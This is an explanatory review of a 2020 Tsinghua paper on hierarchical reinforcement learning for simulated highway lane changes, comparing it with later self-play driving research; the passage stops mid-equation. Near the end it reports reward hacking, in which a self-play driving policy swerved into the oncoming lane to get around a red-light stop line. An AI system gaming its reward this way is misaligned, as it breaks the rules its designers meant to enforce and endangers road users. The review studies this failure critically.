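# Hierarchical reinforcement learning for self-driving decisions without labelled driving data (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2020)

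## What problem did the paper address, and why did it avoid human driving labels?

A self-driving car needs software that turns information about the road, such as the distance to the car in front, into steering and acceleration. Engineers can write rules for this, train a neural network to copy human drivers, or let a network learn by trial and error in a simulator. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Decision-Making without Reliance on Labeled Driving Data*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2020) used trial and error to teach a simulated car to drive on a two-lane highway. One network picked a maneuver (stay in lane, change left, or change right), and other networks controlled steering and acceleration. None of them trained on recordings of human driving.

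Jingliang Duan, Shengbo Eben Li, Yang Guan, Qi Sun and Bo Cheng worked at the School of Vehicle and Mobility at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They published the final version of the paper in *IET Intelligent Transport Systems* in May 2020. Li, the corresponding author, had been an associate professor at Tsinghua since 2014 and became a full professor in 2020, according to the university's faculty page *Shengbo Eben LI*.

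### Rules and recordings

A self-driving car's perception system locates the lanes and the other cars, and its decision-making software uses that information to control the actuators that turn the wheels and change the speed. Suppose a car going 90 km/h in the right lane of a highway comes up behind a truck going 70. Many times a second, the software has to decide whether to brake or overtake, and then how far to turn the wheels and how hard to accelerate.

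In the rule-based approach, a programmer writes down the conditions for each choice. Duan and colleagues give the example of Junior, Stanford's entry in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars. Junior ran on a finite state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed list of modes and has rules for switching between them. Its 13 modes included forward driving, waiting at a stop sign, making a U-turn, and waiting for another car that moves out of turn at a four-way stop, but it had no rules for traffic lights. The system worked well enough for Junior to post the second-fastest time, though it once pulled out in front of another robot with an uncomfortably small gap. Stanford's team had lowered the merging thresholds after Junior drove too cautiously in the qualifying rounds, and the new settings were too low for faster traffic.

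Imitation learning replaces the rules with examples. Each example pairs a recorded situation with what the driver did in it, and training adjusts the network until its output comes close to the driver's action. Duan and colleagues trace the idea to ALVINN, a network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. The first version of ALVINN, however, did not learn from a human driver. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the direction that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead, because collecting enough real images looked too difficult. Duan and colleagues avoided human driving labels for much the same reason. Pomerleau introduced a human driver in a follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, in which the network learned in about five minutes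 while a person drove the van at 4 mph.

The modern reference point is Nvidia's PilotNet. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) collected about 72 hours of driving, with video from behind the windscreen and the steering angle from the car's internal data bus. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the trained network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The training data also excluded these manoeuvres, because the team kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, so PilotNet never had to decide whether to overtake.

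### Learning from reward, with a truck ahead

In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct action. At each time step $t$, the car observes a **state** $s_t$, which in this example consists of its own speed (90 km/h), the truck's speed (70 km/h) and the gap between them (11 metres). It then takes an **action** $a_t$, such as braking or holding its speed. The simulator moves both vehicles, and the car receives a numerical **reward** $r_t$ and observes the next state. The designers set the reward rule in advance. In this example, the reward is 1 for every step without a collision and 0 for a collision, which ends the trial.

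The car's aim is a high **discounted return**, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Duan and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99 and simulate 40 steps a second. A car that never crashes collects $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. A car that holds its speed closes the 11 metres in two seconds, or 80 steps, and collects about 55.

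A **policy** $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance 30% for braking and 70% for holding speed. The **value function** $V_\pi(s)$ is the average return the car can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. For the car behind the truck it might be 65. This value is low even though the car still earns the full reward of 1 at each step, because it includes expected losses of reward later on.

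**Actor-critic** methods train one network for the policy (the actor) and one for the value function (the critic). Suppose the critic's estimate is 65, the car happens to brake, and the next few rewards plus the critic's estimate for the state it reaches come to 80. Braking went 15 better than expected, so training makes it more probable. Had the car held its speed and ended up with 58, training would have made that less probable, by an amount in proportion to the shortfall of 7. In symbols, the policy's parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

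$$(R_t - V(s_t))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t|s_t;\theta)$$

while the critic's estimate moves toward the observed return. The car learns to brake without ever having seen a human do it, though a human did decide that collisions should end the reward.

### The case against human labels

Duan and colleagues choose reinforcement learning by ruling out the alternatives. They argue that writing rules by hand is unrealistic in traffic, because engineers would have to anticipate everything that matters for driving and every rule that safety requires. The wording closely follows Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), who used the same point in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* to recommend copying human drivers, so this argument gives no reason to prefer trial and error over imitation.

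Some rule-based planners can handle arrangements of cars that their programmers never foresaw. One planner in the 2020 paper's survey generates several feasible paths and scores each for collision risk, travel time, comfort and traffic law. The programmer still has to get the scoring right, as Stanford's team found with its merging thresholds, but the same is true of reinforcement learning, because a reward function is also a scoring rule.

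The main complaint against imitation is that the network needs recordings of every kind of traffic situation, and there are a great many. Duan and colleagues call these recordings "hand-labeled", which is misleading, since the steering labels take no extra work once someone is driving. The expense lies in driving far enough, and how far depends on the task. Under a hundred hours of driving was enough for lane keeping on highways and local roads, in sun and in rain. PilotNet even picked out a partly hidden construction vehicle of a sort that, as far as its developers knew, had never appeared in its training data. Networks do generalise to cases similar to those they have seen, but rare events are harder. An event that happens once in a thousand hours of driving has about a 7% chance of appearing in 72 hours of recordings.

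A stronger version of this complaint, which Duan and colleagues don't make, is that recordings of competent drivers hardly ever show a car that has drifted out of position, and more hours of competent driving won't change that. A network that copies these drivers makes a small error, reaches a state that was rare in its training data, and makes a larger error. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such compounding errors as a limitation that persisted even after researchers began giving imitation networks route commands. Pomerleau had already warned that a network must be shown how to recover from mistakes. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that human driving alone was "not sufficient" and added artificially shifted and rotated images, each with a steering label that would bring the car back within two seconds. That fix takes little effort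 and worked for lane keeping. Trial and error addresses the problem more directly, because the car encounters the results of its own mistakes during training.

Learning in simulation also has a coverage problem, because the car meets only the situations its simulator can produce. Duan and colleagues object that rules and imitation both need large amounts of driving data for "testing or training", but a policy trained without recordings still needs evidence that it is safe on real roads.

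### Two drivers and a stalled truck

Duan and colleagues' remaining objection to imitation is that different drivers do different things in the same situation. They argue that this makes the problem ill-posed for regression, in which a network is trained to output one number.

Put the truck at a standstill in the middle lane of three. Half of the recorded drivers turn their front wheels 5° to the left, half turn them 5° to the right, and anything under 4° either way hits the truck. A network with a single steering output $y$, trained as PilotNet was to minimise squared error, faces an average error of

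$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y-5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(y+5)^2 = y^2 + 25$$

The error is smallest at $y = 0$, which steers the car straight into the truck. The error there is 25, compared with 50 for copying either group of drivers. If the split is uneven and 70% go left, the best output is $0.7 \times 5 - 0.3 \times 5 = 2°$, which still causes a collision. Strictly speaking, the problem is well posed because it has exactly one solution, but that solution is a bad way to drive.

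This problem was known well before 2020. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, showed that training on squared error yields averages, and pointed out that the average of several correct values need not be correct. Bishop instead had the network output a probability distribution. For the stalled truck, the distribution would have one peak near 5° left, another near 5° right and almost nothing in between, and the car could steer for either peak. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) covers mixture density networks for learning from noisy human demonstrations, along with several other methods for demonstrations that fall into distinct groups.

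ALVINN had a crude form of the remedy from the start. It had 45 output units, one for each steering direction, and the van followed the most active one. At a fork in the road, the network could produce two separate peaks, so the van did not steer for the middle. However, the chosen direction tended to swing between the two branches. A distribution over actions prevents the averaging, but the car also needs a way to keep to its choice from one moment to the next.

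So the objection is sound against networks with a single steering output, like PilotNet, but has little force against human labels in general. The policies in the 2020 paper output a probability for each of a few steering changes, and a network of that form could also have learned from human recordings. Some of the disagreement also comes from missing information. Guan and colleagues note that the right action for the same view of the road can depend on where the driver is heading, and that giving the network the route command as an input removes this ambiguity.

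*Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most end-to-end models still reduce what they have learned to a single path or control output. *VADv2* (ICLR 2026) replaces regression with a probability distribution over a large set of possible plans, which it learns from human demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning handles the stalled truck without special measures. Passing on the left and passing on the right earn the same return, and driving straight on earns less, so a policy that picks from a list of actions has no reason to settle on the middle. Duan and colleagues conclude that the method relies on neither hand-written rules nor human driving data. The claim about driving data is true of their training, but the claim about rules is much less accurate, since they acknowledge that human experts usually design the reward, and they also chose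 what the car observes and how the surrounding traffic moves. Their process of elimination also leaves out mixed methods such as CIRL, a driving system listed by Guan and colleagues that combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

### No labels, or not many?

The title describes a method "without reliance" on labelled driving data, while the abstract and conclusion say only that the method does not depend on a "large amount" of it. Training entirely in a simulator supports the title's stronger claim, as long as that claim refers only to training the networks. The stronger claim is the one worth testing, because the weaker one barely distinguishes the method from imitation. Bojarski and colleagues also described their data, less than a hundred hours of driving, as a small amount.

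### Why a hierarchy

Learning without recordings of human driving is harder in one respect, because a reward may arrive long after the decisions that earned it, whereas a recording shows what the driver did at every instant. At 40 decisions a second, a one-kilometre trip at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds and 1,440 decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at the end of that trip counts at the start for about half a millionth of its size. Overtaking the truck involves a shorter delay, with the risky lane change coming some seconds before the benefit of higher speed. *Deep Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Distinct Behaviors* also gives delayed rewards as one reason that a single undivided policy has trouble learning to drive.

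Earlier reinforcement-learning systems had driven cars in TORCS, a racing simulator, but Duan and colleagues say that work dealt only with steering and acceleration, not the choice of maneuver. They considered driving tasks with long sequences of decisions hard to solve that way, so they used one network to decide whether to overtake and another to steer the car through the maneuver.

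## How does the two-level policy choose and carry out a maneuver?

The simulated highway has a slow right lane, with speed limits of 60 to 100 km/h, and a fast left lane, with limits of 100 to 120 km/h. The car starts at a random place in either lane and has to reach a destination 500 to 1,000 metres ahead, also in either lane, as fast as it can without a collision or traffic violation. If the start and the destination are both in the right lane, the fastest trip takes two lane changes. Suppose the car is in the right lane at 90 km/h, a truck ahead is going 70, and the destination is still far off.

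### From 26 numbers to a maneuver

The policy works from 26 numbers, not camera images. Three are the car's front wheel angle, speed and acceleration. Nine describe the road and the car's place on it: the car's angle to the road, its distances to the three lane lines, its current lane, and the upper and lower speed limits of both lanes. Another twelve give the distance, speed and acceleration of four other cars, one ahead and one behind in each lane. The last two are the destination's lane and its distance. The simulator adds random error to all of these except the two lane numbers and four speed limits. The error is, for example, up to 5 cm for the distances to the lane lines, 1 metre for the distances to other cars and 1 km/h for those cars' speeds.

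The master policy takes in all 26 numbers and outputs a preference $h$ for each of the three maneuvers. A softmax function turns the preferences into probabilities:

$$\pi(a|s;\theta) = \frac{e^{h(a|s;\theta)}}{\sum_b e^{h(b|s;\theta)}}$$

A filter rules out any maneuver that is impossible in the current lane, so a car in the right lane can only stay there or change left. If the preferences are 2 for changing left and 1 for staying, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. The filter is a hand-written rule based only on which lane the car is in. It doesn't check for a gap in the traffic, so the master policy has to learn about gaps from experience.

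### Small changes, 40 times a second

When the master policy picks the left lane change, one network controls the steering and another controls the acceleration. Each chooses one of nine values 40 times a second. The steering network changes the front wheel angle by −0.8° to 0.8°, in steps of 0.2°. The acceleration network changes the acceleration by −0.2 to 0.2 m/s², in steps of 0.05 m/s².

Earlier systems output the wheel angle and acceleration directly, which Duan and colleagues call unreasonable because it ignores the physical limits of the actuators. Such a system can command 5° left and then 5° right one 25-millisecond step later. When the policy outputs increments instead, the same change takes at least 13 steps, or a third of a second. The limit also applies in an emergency. Going from steady speed to braking at 4 m/s² takes 20 steps, during which a car travelling at 90 km/h covers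 about 12 metres.

A single network controlling both steering and speed would have to choose among 81 combinations. Using a separate network for each gives each one fewer options and allows separate rewards. The simulated vehicle model still includes the physical interaction between steering and speed.

Each network also receives only part of the 26 numbers. For driving in lane, the steering network gets six: wheel angle, speed, acceleration, angle to the road, and the distances to the two lines of the current lane. The acceleration network gets seven: speed, acceleration, the lane's two speed limits, and the distance, speed and acceleration of the car in front. The lane-change networks get 17, which include the car behind in the target lane but not the one behind in the current lane. Duan and colleagues limit the inputs because a network with all of them would first have to learn which ones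 matter. But this leaves out some useful information. When the car brakes in its lane, for example, the acceleration network has no input showing whether another car is close behind.

### What earns a reward

Duan and colleagues present the hierarchy as a way to "eliminate the burden of engineers", because one network for the whole task would need a complicated reward. Their design instead needs seven simple rewards, two for each maneuver and one for the master policy.

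| Network | Reward at each step | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| In-lane steering | 1 | 0 for crossing a lane line |
| In-lane acceleration | 1.6 to 2 within the speed limits, 0.5 or less outside them | 0 for a collision |
| Lane-change steering | −0.5 | 100 for success, −100 for failure or for crossing the line on the wrong side |
| Lane-change acceleration | −0.5 | 100 for success, −100 for failure or for hitting the car in front |
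| Master policy | 1 in the fast lane, 0.5 in the slow lane | 200 at the destination, 0 for missing it, a collision or a traffic violation |

The in-lane acceleration reward depends on the speed $V$ and on the lane's lower and upper limits, $V_L$ and $V_U$:

$$r = \begin{cases} 2 - 0.01\,(V_U - V) & \text{within the limits} \\ 0.5 - 0.01\,(V - V_U) & \text{up to 20 km/h too fast} \\ 0.5 - 0.01\,(V_L - V) & \text{up to 40 km/h too slow} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise, or in a collision} \end{cases}$$

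In the fast lane, the reward per step varies little within the speed limits: it is 1.80 at 100 km/h, 1.98 at 118 and 2.00 at 120. It drops sharply outside them, to 0.49 at 121 km/h, 0.45 at 125 and 0.40 at 90. Because the speed reading can be off by half a km/h, the best target is slightly below the upper limit.

A reward of 0 is a weak deterrent to collisions. A car stuck in the fast lane behind another doing 90 km/h earns 0.40 a step by following it forever, a discounted total of 40. If it instead holds 100 km/h for 26 steps, about two-thirds of a second, and then hits the car in front, it earns 41. This crash therefore earns more than following forever, though it isn't the best available choice, because the car could also close the gap and then slow down.

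### When a lane change is over

A lane change ends when the car's centre crosses the line between the lanes. The in-lane policy then takes control and straightens the car. Without a clear end point, the lane-change policy would also have to learn to drive in the new lane, which the in-lane policy already does.

After the car crosses the line, Duan and colleagues count the lane change as a success and give the reward of 100 only if the car has no collision and crosses no lane line in the next 5 seconds, or 200 steps. Without this condition, the car could earn the reward by crossing so steeply that it runs out of the far side of the new lane, or by cutting in just ahead of a faster car. The reward therefore depends partly on how well the in-lane policy recovers from the car's position after the crossing.

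The penalty of 0.5 per step discourages delay, but with discounting it never totals more than 50, so waiting for a gap incurs a smaller penalty than forcing a lane change that is bound to fail. The value of a success is less clear, because Duan and colleagues don't say whether they give the reward of 100 at the moment of crossing or 5 seconds later. If they give it later and the discount applies, it is worth only 13 at the crossing.

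### When to return to the slow lane

The master policy is trained after the three maneuver policies, so its reward doesn't need to account for steering or braking. The car earns an extra 0.5 per step in the fast lane, which favours overtaking the truck. If the destination is in the slow lane, the car must eventually give up that bonus to earn the 200 for reaching it.

The paper contains no calculation of when this pays, but its numbers allow one. Assume that the master policy decides at every 40 Hz step with a discount of 0.99, that the car is equally fast in both lanes, and that a lane change takes no time. With $n$ steps to go, returning now earns 0.5 a step and then 200, while staying in the fast lane to the end earns 1 a step and then nothing. Returning is better when

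$$200 \times 0.99^n > 0.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^n}{1 - 0.99}$$

This holds when $0.99^n$ is above 0.2, or within about 160 steps (4 seconds) of the destination. At that limit, the 200 is discounted to 40, which equals the lost bonus. Farther away, never returning scores higher than returning at once, and the best plan is to return at the last possible moment. At 110 km/h, 4 seconds is about 120 metres, and a real lane change uses up part of that distance.

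The answer depends heavily on how often the master policy decides. Duan and colleagues don't specify this, saying only that the whole system runs at 40 Hz. If the master policy decided once a second, with the same reward and discount per decision, the threshold would be 160 seconds, which is longer than the trip.

Missing the destination and crashing both end the trip with a reward of 0. Two seconds before the destination, a car that stays in the fast lane can still collect a reward of 55. A lane change with a 50% chance of an immediate crash has an expected return of 59, so the reward favours changing lanes.

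Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) had analysed this kind of problem in general terms in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They argue that keeping the probability of an accident below $p$ requires a penalty much larger than $1/p$, so a probability of one in a billion requires a penalty far above a billion. Penalties that large and rare make the returns vary so much from trial to trial that learning becomes impractical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore left safety to a trajectory planner with limits that learning could not alter. The Tsinghua lab also turned to explicit constraints in 2021.

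### Training with 32 simulated cars

Duan and colleagues call their training method asynchronous parallel reinforcement learning (APRL). It runs 32 simulated cars, or car-learners, each in its own traffic. They modelled it on A3C, an actor-critic method. Mnih, Badia and colleagues tested A3C on Atari games and in TORCS in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

A single car provides poor training data because its situation hardly changes in 25 milliseconds, so successive updates are nearly identical. Many cars in different situations provide more varied data. Earlier methods got this variety by storing old experience and replaying it at random, which takes more memory and rules out learning methods that need data from the current policy.

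At each step, every car-learner copies the latest shared networks, chooses an action, and stores the reward and the next state. Once it has ten steps of experience, it estimates the return from the first of them:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{9} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^{10} V(s_{t+10}; w)$$

The first term adds up ten actual rewards, and the second uses the critic, with parameters $w$, to estimate the rewards after that. Suppose the in-lane steering network keeps the car in its lane for ten steps and reaches a state with an estimated value of 80. After discounting, the rewards come to 9.6 and the estimate to 72.4, so $R_t$ is about 82. Using ten steps speeds up learning because each reward directly affects the estimates for ten earlier states instead of one.

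The critic's loss is the squared error:

$$L_t(w) = (R_t - V(s_t;w))^2$$

The policy follows the same actor-critic rule as in the truck example, with one term added:

$$d\theta = (R_t - V(s_t;w))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t|s_t;\theta) + \beta\,\nabla_\theta H(\pi)$$

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s_t;\theta) \log \pi(a|s_t;\theta)$$

The second term of the update rewards **entropy** $H$, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. With nine actions, entropy is 2.2 when all are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. This entropy bonus has a weight $\beta$ of only 0.01, but it discourages the policy from settling on one action before trying the others. Mnih and colleagues trace the technique to 1991 work that found it especially helpful on tasks requiring hierarchical behaviour.

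APRL then averages the gradients from the 32 cars and applies the result to the shared networks once every 32 actions, one per car. In A3C, each learner updates the shared networks without waiting for the others. Despite its name, asynchronous parallel reinforcement learning (APRL) is closer to A2C, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Transportation Research* (2020) describes as the synchronous variant of A3C, because it averages across all learners at each step.

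The method uses 14 networks during training. Each of the three maneuvers has two policies and two critics, and the master policy has one critic. After training, the car needs only the seven policies. Each network is small, with two hidden layers of 256 units. The output layer has nine values for a steering or acceleration policy, three for the master policy, and one for a critic. The master policy has about 73,000 parameters. The learning rate is 0.0001, and a trial lasts at most 5,000 steps, or 125 seconds.

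The discount of 0.99, the entropy weight and the RMSProp optimiser's decay factor of 0.99 are the same as in Mnih and colleagues' Atari experiments. The discount is less suited to a car making 40 decisions a second, because a reward loses half its value in 1.7 seconds. Chen, Wang and Tomizuka (2018) used 0.999 at 50 decisions a second in their hierarchical driving system, so a reward two seconds away kept 90% of its value, compared with 45% in APRL. Their discount would roughly double the window for returning to the slow lane, to 8 seconds.

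### Maneuvers as options

Duan and colleagues took the idea of the hierarchy from the **options framework**, which Sutton, Precup and Singh described in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). An option is a course of action that can last many steps. It consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow, and a probability of stopping in each state. In Sutton and colleagues' example of opening a door, the option can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and it stops when the door is open.

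The left lane change fits this definition well. It can start anywhere in the right lane, its policy consists of the steering and acceleration networks, and it stops when the car's centre crosses the line. The rewards of 100 and −100 serve as what Sutton and colleagues call subgoal values, which measure how desirable it is for an option to end in a particular state. Driving in lane fits less well because it has no natural end, and Duan and colleagues don't define one.

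If the master policy can choose again at every step, no maneuver has to run to its end. Sutton and colleagues showed that interrupting an option whenever another option has a higher expected return never makes the result worse. In one example, a traveller moving between landmarks needed 600 steps when it had to reach each landmark before choosing the next, and 474 when it could switch early. On a highway, interruption would let the car abandon a lane change if another driver sped up to close the gap. But the guarantee doesn't cover random switches. A master policy that drew a new maneuver 40 times a second, with odds of 73 to 27, would keep starting and abandoning the lane change.

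Sutton and colleagues took the subgoals as given and did not settle how to choose them. Duan and colleagues chose theirs by hand, partly on the evidence of human driving. They justify the three maneuvers by saying that these make up more than 98% of highway driving, citing *Estimation of driving style in naturalistic highway traffic using maneuver transition probabilities* by Li, Li, Cheng and Green (2017). They did not train any network on that data, but they used it to help decide which networks to build.

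### Was the two-level design new?

*Deep Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Distinct Behaviors*, a June 2018 conference paper by Chen, Wang and Tomizuka of the University of California, Berkeley, already included the choice of maneuver, although Duan and colleagues claimed in 2020 that earlier reinforcement learning for driving had left it out. In the 2018 paper's simulation, a car approaches a crosswalk and the traffic light turns yellow for three seconds. A high-level network decides whether to stop or pass, and one of two low-level networks then sets the acceleration.

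Chen and colleagues also used this training order. They trained the stop and pass networks first, for 2,000 iterations each, and then needed only 150 more for the combined system. A single network without a hierarchy did much worse even after 5,000 iterations, because it settled on always trying to pass. Duan and colleagues cite the options framework but not Chen and colleagues' paper.

There were other precedents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a learned policy to decide whether to change lanes, how fast to go and which cars to give way to, but the policy started from imitation of human drivers and the trajectory planner involved no learning. They also pointed out that decisions such as changing lanes can be made about once a second instead of every tenth of a second, which shortens the sequence of decisions tenfold. *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement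 Learning* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2018) trained a network to make speed and lane-change decisions for a truck and trailer on a highway. *Driving Decision and Control for Autonomous Lane Change* (2019) used reinforcement learning both to decide when to change lanes and to control speed. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Method for Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Planning* (Qiao, Tyree and colleagues, November 2019) described a hierarchy whose low-level policies could be reused in similar tasks. Duan and colleagues expect the same of their maneuver policies.

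A narrower, more defensible claim is that Duan and colleagues trained the choice of maneuver, the steering and the acceleration all by trial and error, in continuous two-lane traffic, without the imitation that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had used to get started. The Berkeley car had no steering to learn, and its networks received no information about other vehicles.

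## How well did it drive, and has the case against human data held up?

Duan and colleagues tested their policies in a simulator they built in Python, with one module for traffic and another for the car's physics. In each test trip, the car starts in the slow lane at a random speed, with its destination 800 to 1,000 metres ahead in the same lane, so a good trip takes about half a minute and two lane changes.

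### Forty hours of practice

Duan and colleagues ran the training ten times with 32 simulated cars and compared the results with training on a single car. With 32 cars, the master policy levelled off after about 10 epochs of 1,000 network updates each, in-lane steering after 30, in-lane acceleration after 50, and the lane changes after about 60. Steering was quicker to learn than acceleration because steering mistakes show up sooner. A car that steers badly can cross a lane line within 20 steps, or half a second, but one that accelerates too much may drive for hundreds of steps before it hits the car in front.

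The single car learned in-lane driving more slowly and less well than the 32 cars did, and it never learned to change lanes. Duan and colleagues attribute that failure to the larger number of inputs that lane changes require. The car may also have had too little practice. If it updated its networks at every step, as the group did, it got 25 seconds of driving per epoch, while the group got 13 minutes in total.

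The whole system's performance levelled off after about 180 epochs, or 5.8 million steps, if the steering and acceleration networks for each maneuver trained in parallel. That equals 40 hours of simulated driving, compared with the 72 hours of recordings Nvidia used for PilotNet. PilotNet never changed lanes, but it had to learn from camera images instead of 26 clean numerical inputs.

### One trip, and a car that stayed in the slow lane

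Duan and colleagues show one trip in detail. The car set off in the slow lane at about 65 km/h, moved to the fast lane and sped up to 118, just under the limit. Near the destination it returned to the slow lane and finished at about 86.

The car also kept close to the middle of its lane, although the steering reward is the same anywhere between the lines. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which estimates lower future reward near a line because noisy readings and high speed make an accidental crossing likely there. The car learned this human driving habit without any human examples.

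To test whether the hierarchy mattered, Duan, Li and colleagues also trained a flat policy, with one steering network and one acceleration network for the whole trip. Both networks received all 26 inputs and a reward similar to the master policy's. In a comparison over 20 simulations, the flat policy had not learned to use the fast lane. It had collided so often while changing lanes in training that it learned to stay in its lane.

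The size of the difference is unclear. In the results section, the flat policy is "about 25% slower", while in the conclusion, the hierarchical policy cuts driving time by 25%. If the flat policy took 25% longer, say 40 seconds instead of 32, the reduction would be 20%. The two figures agree only if "slower" refers to average speed. Either way, the speed limits alone can't explain the gap, because driving at 120 km/h instead of 100 cuts driving time by 17%. The flat policy must have averaged less than its lane's limit, presumably because it was stuck behind slower cars.

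However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy, because the hierarchical system also earned 100 points for each successful lane change. If the flat policy's reward followed the master policy's, it got only an extra half point per step for being in the fast lane. With a bonus for lane changes, the flat policy might have learned to overtake too.

### Seven times the noise

Duan and colleagues also increased the random errors that the simulator adds to the car's readings, without retraining the policies. Making the errors up to seven times larger had little effect on the reward. At seven times, the distance to another car can be wrong by 7 metres, its speed by 7 km/h, the distance to a lane line by 35 cm and the car's angle to the road by 3.5°.

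These errors are probably easier to cope with than their size suggests. If the simulator draws a new error at every step, the 40 errors in a second largely cancel out, and their average is typically within about 0.6 metres of zero. The policy also changes the wheel angle and acceleration only slightly at each step, so one bad reading does little harm. A real sensor that reads 7 metres too far for several seconds would be more dangerous, and the test doesn't cover this.

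Duan and colleagues say that current sensors can usually meet the requirement, and that the result shows "to a certain extent" that the policies could transfer to real cars. It shows that the policies tolerate one difference between the simulator and a real road. Other differences include cars that the sensors miss altogether, actuator delays, and drivers who behave differently from the simulated ones.

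### Was it "smooth and safe"?

Duan and colleagues conclude that their method can make "smooth and safe" decisions on a highway, but they report rewards and driving times without a collision rate. Even if all 20 trips in the comparison ended without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as 14% per trip. Those trips cover at most 20 km in total. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers.

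The evidence for smoothness is a little better, because the policy can change the controls only in small increments. But the car can still go from accelerating at 4 m/s² to braking at 4 m/s² within one second, and the paper has no measure of how often it made changes that abrupt.

The experiments also don't compare the method with a rule-based planner or a network trained on human driving, the two approaches the introduction argues against. They compare reinforcement learning only with other reinforcement learning, and they didn't involve a real car. The results do show that, in a simple simulator, a policy can learn to overtake and return to its lane without driving recordings.

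### The human knowledge that remained

Duan and colleagues built human knowledge into the policy through the rewards, the choice of inputs and the three maneuvers, which they based partly on a study of human driving. Human driving may also have shaped the simulated traffic.

The other cars follow a model that Toledo, Koutsopoulos and Ben-Akiva published in 2007. Duan and colleagues use it as a car-following model, which sets how each car adjusts its speed to the one ahead. They don't mention lane changes by the other cars, so the policy may never have had to deal with a car cutting in. If Toledo and colleagues fitted the model to recordings of human drivers, as researchers often do with such models, then human driving data shaped the traffic in which the policy learned.

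### Traffic made of copies

**Self-play** removes the need for a separate traffic model, because copies of the same policy control all the other road users. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, a team at Apple, used it to train a driving policy without recordings of human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in each world. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors.

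The policy then beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. The last two use situations recorded on real roads. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged that it could have avoided only five. In the others, either the simulated traffic caused the crash, for instance by swerving into the policy's vehicle, or the scenario began with that vehicle already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian.

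This is much stronger evidence than the 2020 paper offers that a car can learn to drive well without human examples. Gigaflow's policy is also flat, meaning it has no hierarchy. In one test, cars in several highway lanes had to merge into one. After 100 million steps, about 17 times as many as the 2020 system trained for, the cars still left their lanes and crashed. They merged reliably from every lane only after 100 billion steps. So the flat policy in the 2020 paper may have failed because it had too little training, and the hierarchy may mainly be a way to learn overtaking with less training.

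With settings that put safety first, the cars in Gigaflow drove more than 3 million km between incidents. That is better than the human average, but the comparison isn't fair because every other driver was a copy of the same cautious policy. The team tested only in simulation and largely left out perception. They also still relied on human choices when they rewarded cars for staying centred in the lane and penalised them for running red lights and stop signs.

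### Rules that the reward left out

A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried a similar approach, aiming to eventually drive a real car in the city. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) report in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that their better-studied policy scored 29 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Their network was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 57 years of driving, so scale may explain much of the gap.

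Some of the failures came from the reward, though. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane that entered the junction. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the end of the line. This manoeuvre, an example of **reward hacking** (earning a good reward in a way the designers did not intend), accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected.

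Another problem was that the cars learned to avoid each other but not which of them should give way. In 63 test scenes, two cars approached a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and one behind a line where it should have yielded. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. When the team hid the lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene.

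Reinforcement learning can in principle fix this with another reward, but Sisask and colleagues had not found a general way to compute whether a car had given way. They suggest adding human data for such cases. This is a difficulty for the 2020 argument, which assumes that recordings are the expensive part, because a programmer may struggle to define giving way even though a driver can demonstrate it in a few seconds.

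### Half an hour of human driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving data it takes to improve training. They point out that a car rewarded only for arriving safely might drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. One of them, Eugene Vinitsky, had also worked on Gigaflow.

First, they trained a network to imitate a small set of recordings. They then froze this network, called the anchor, and trained a new policy by self-play with a penalty for departing from it:

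$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|o)\big) \right]$$

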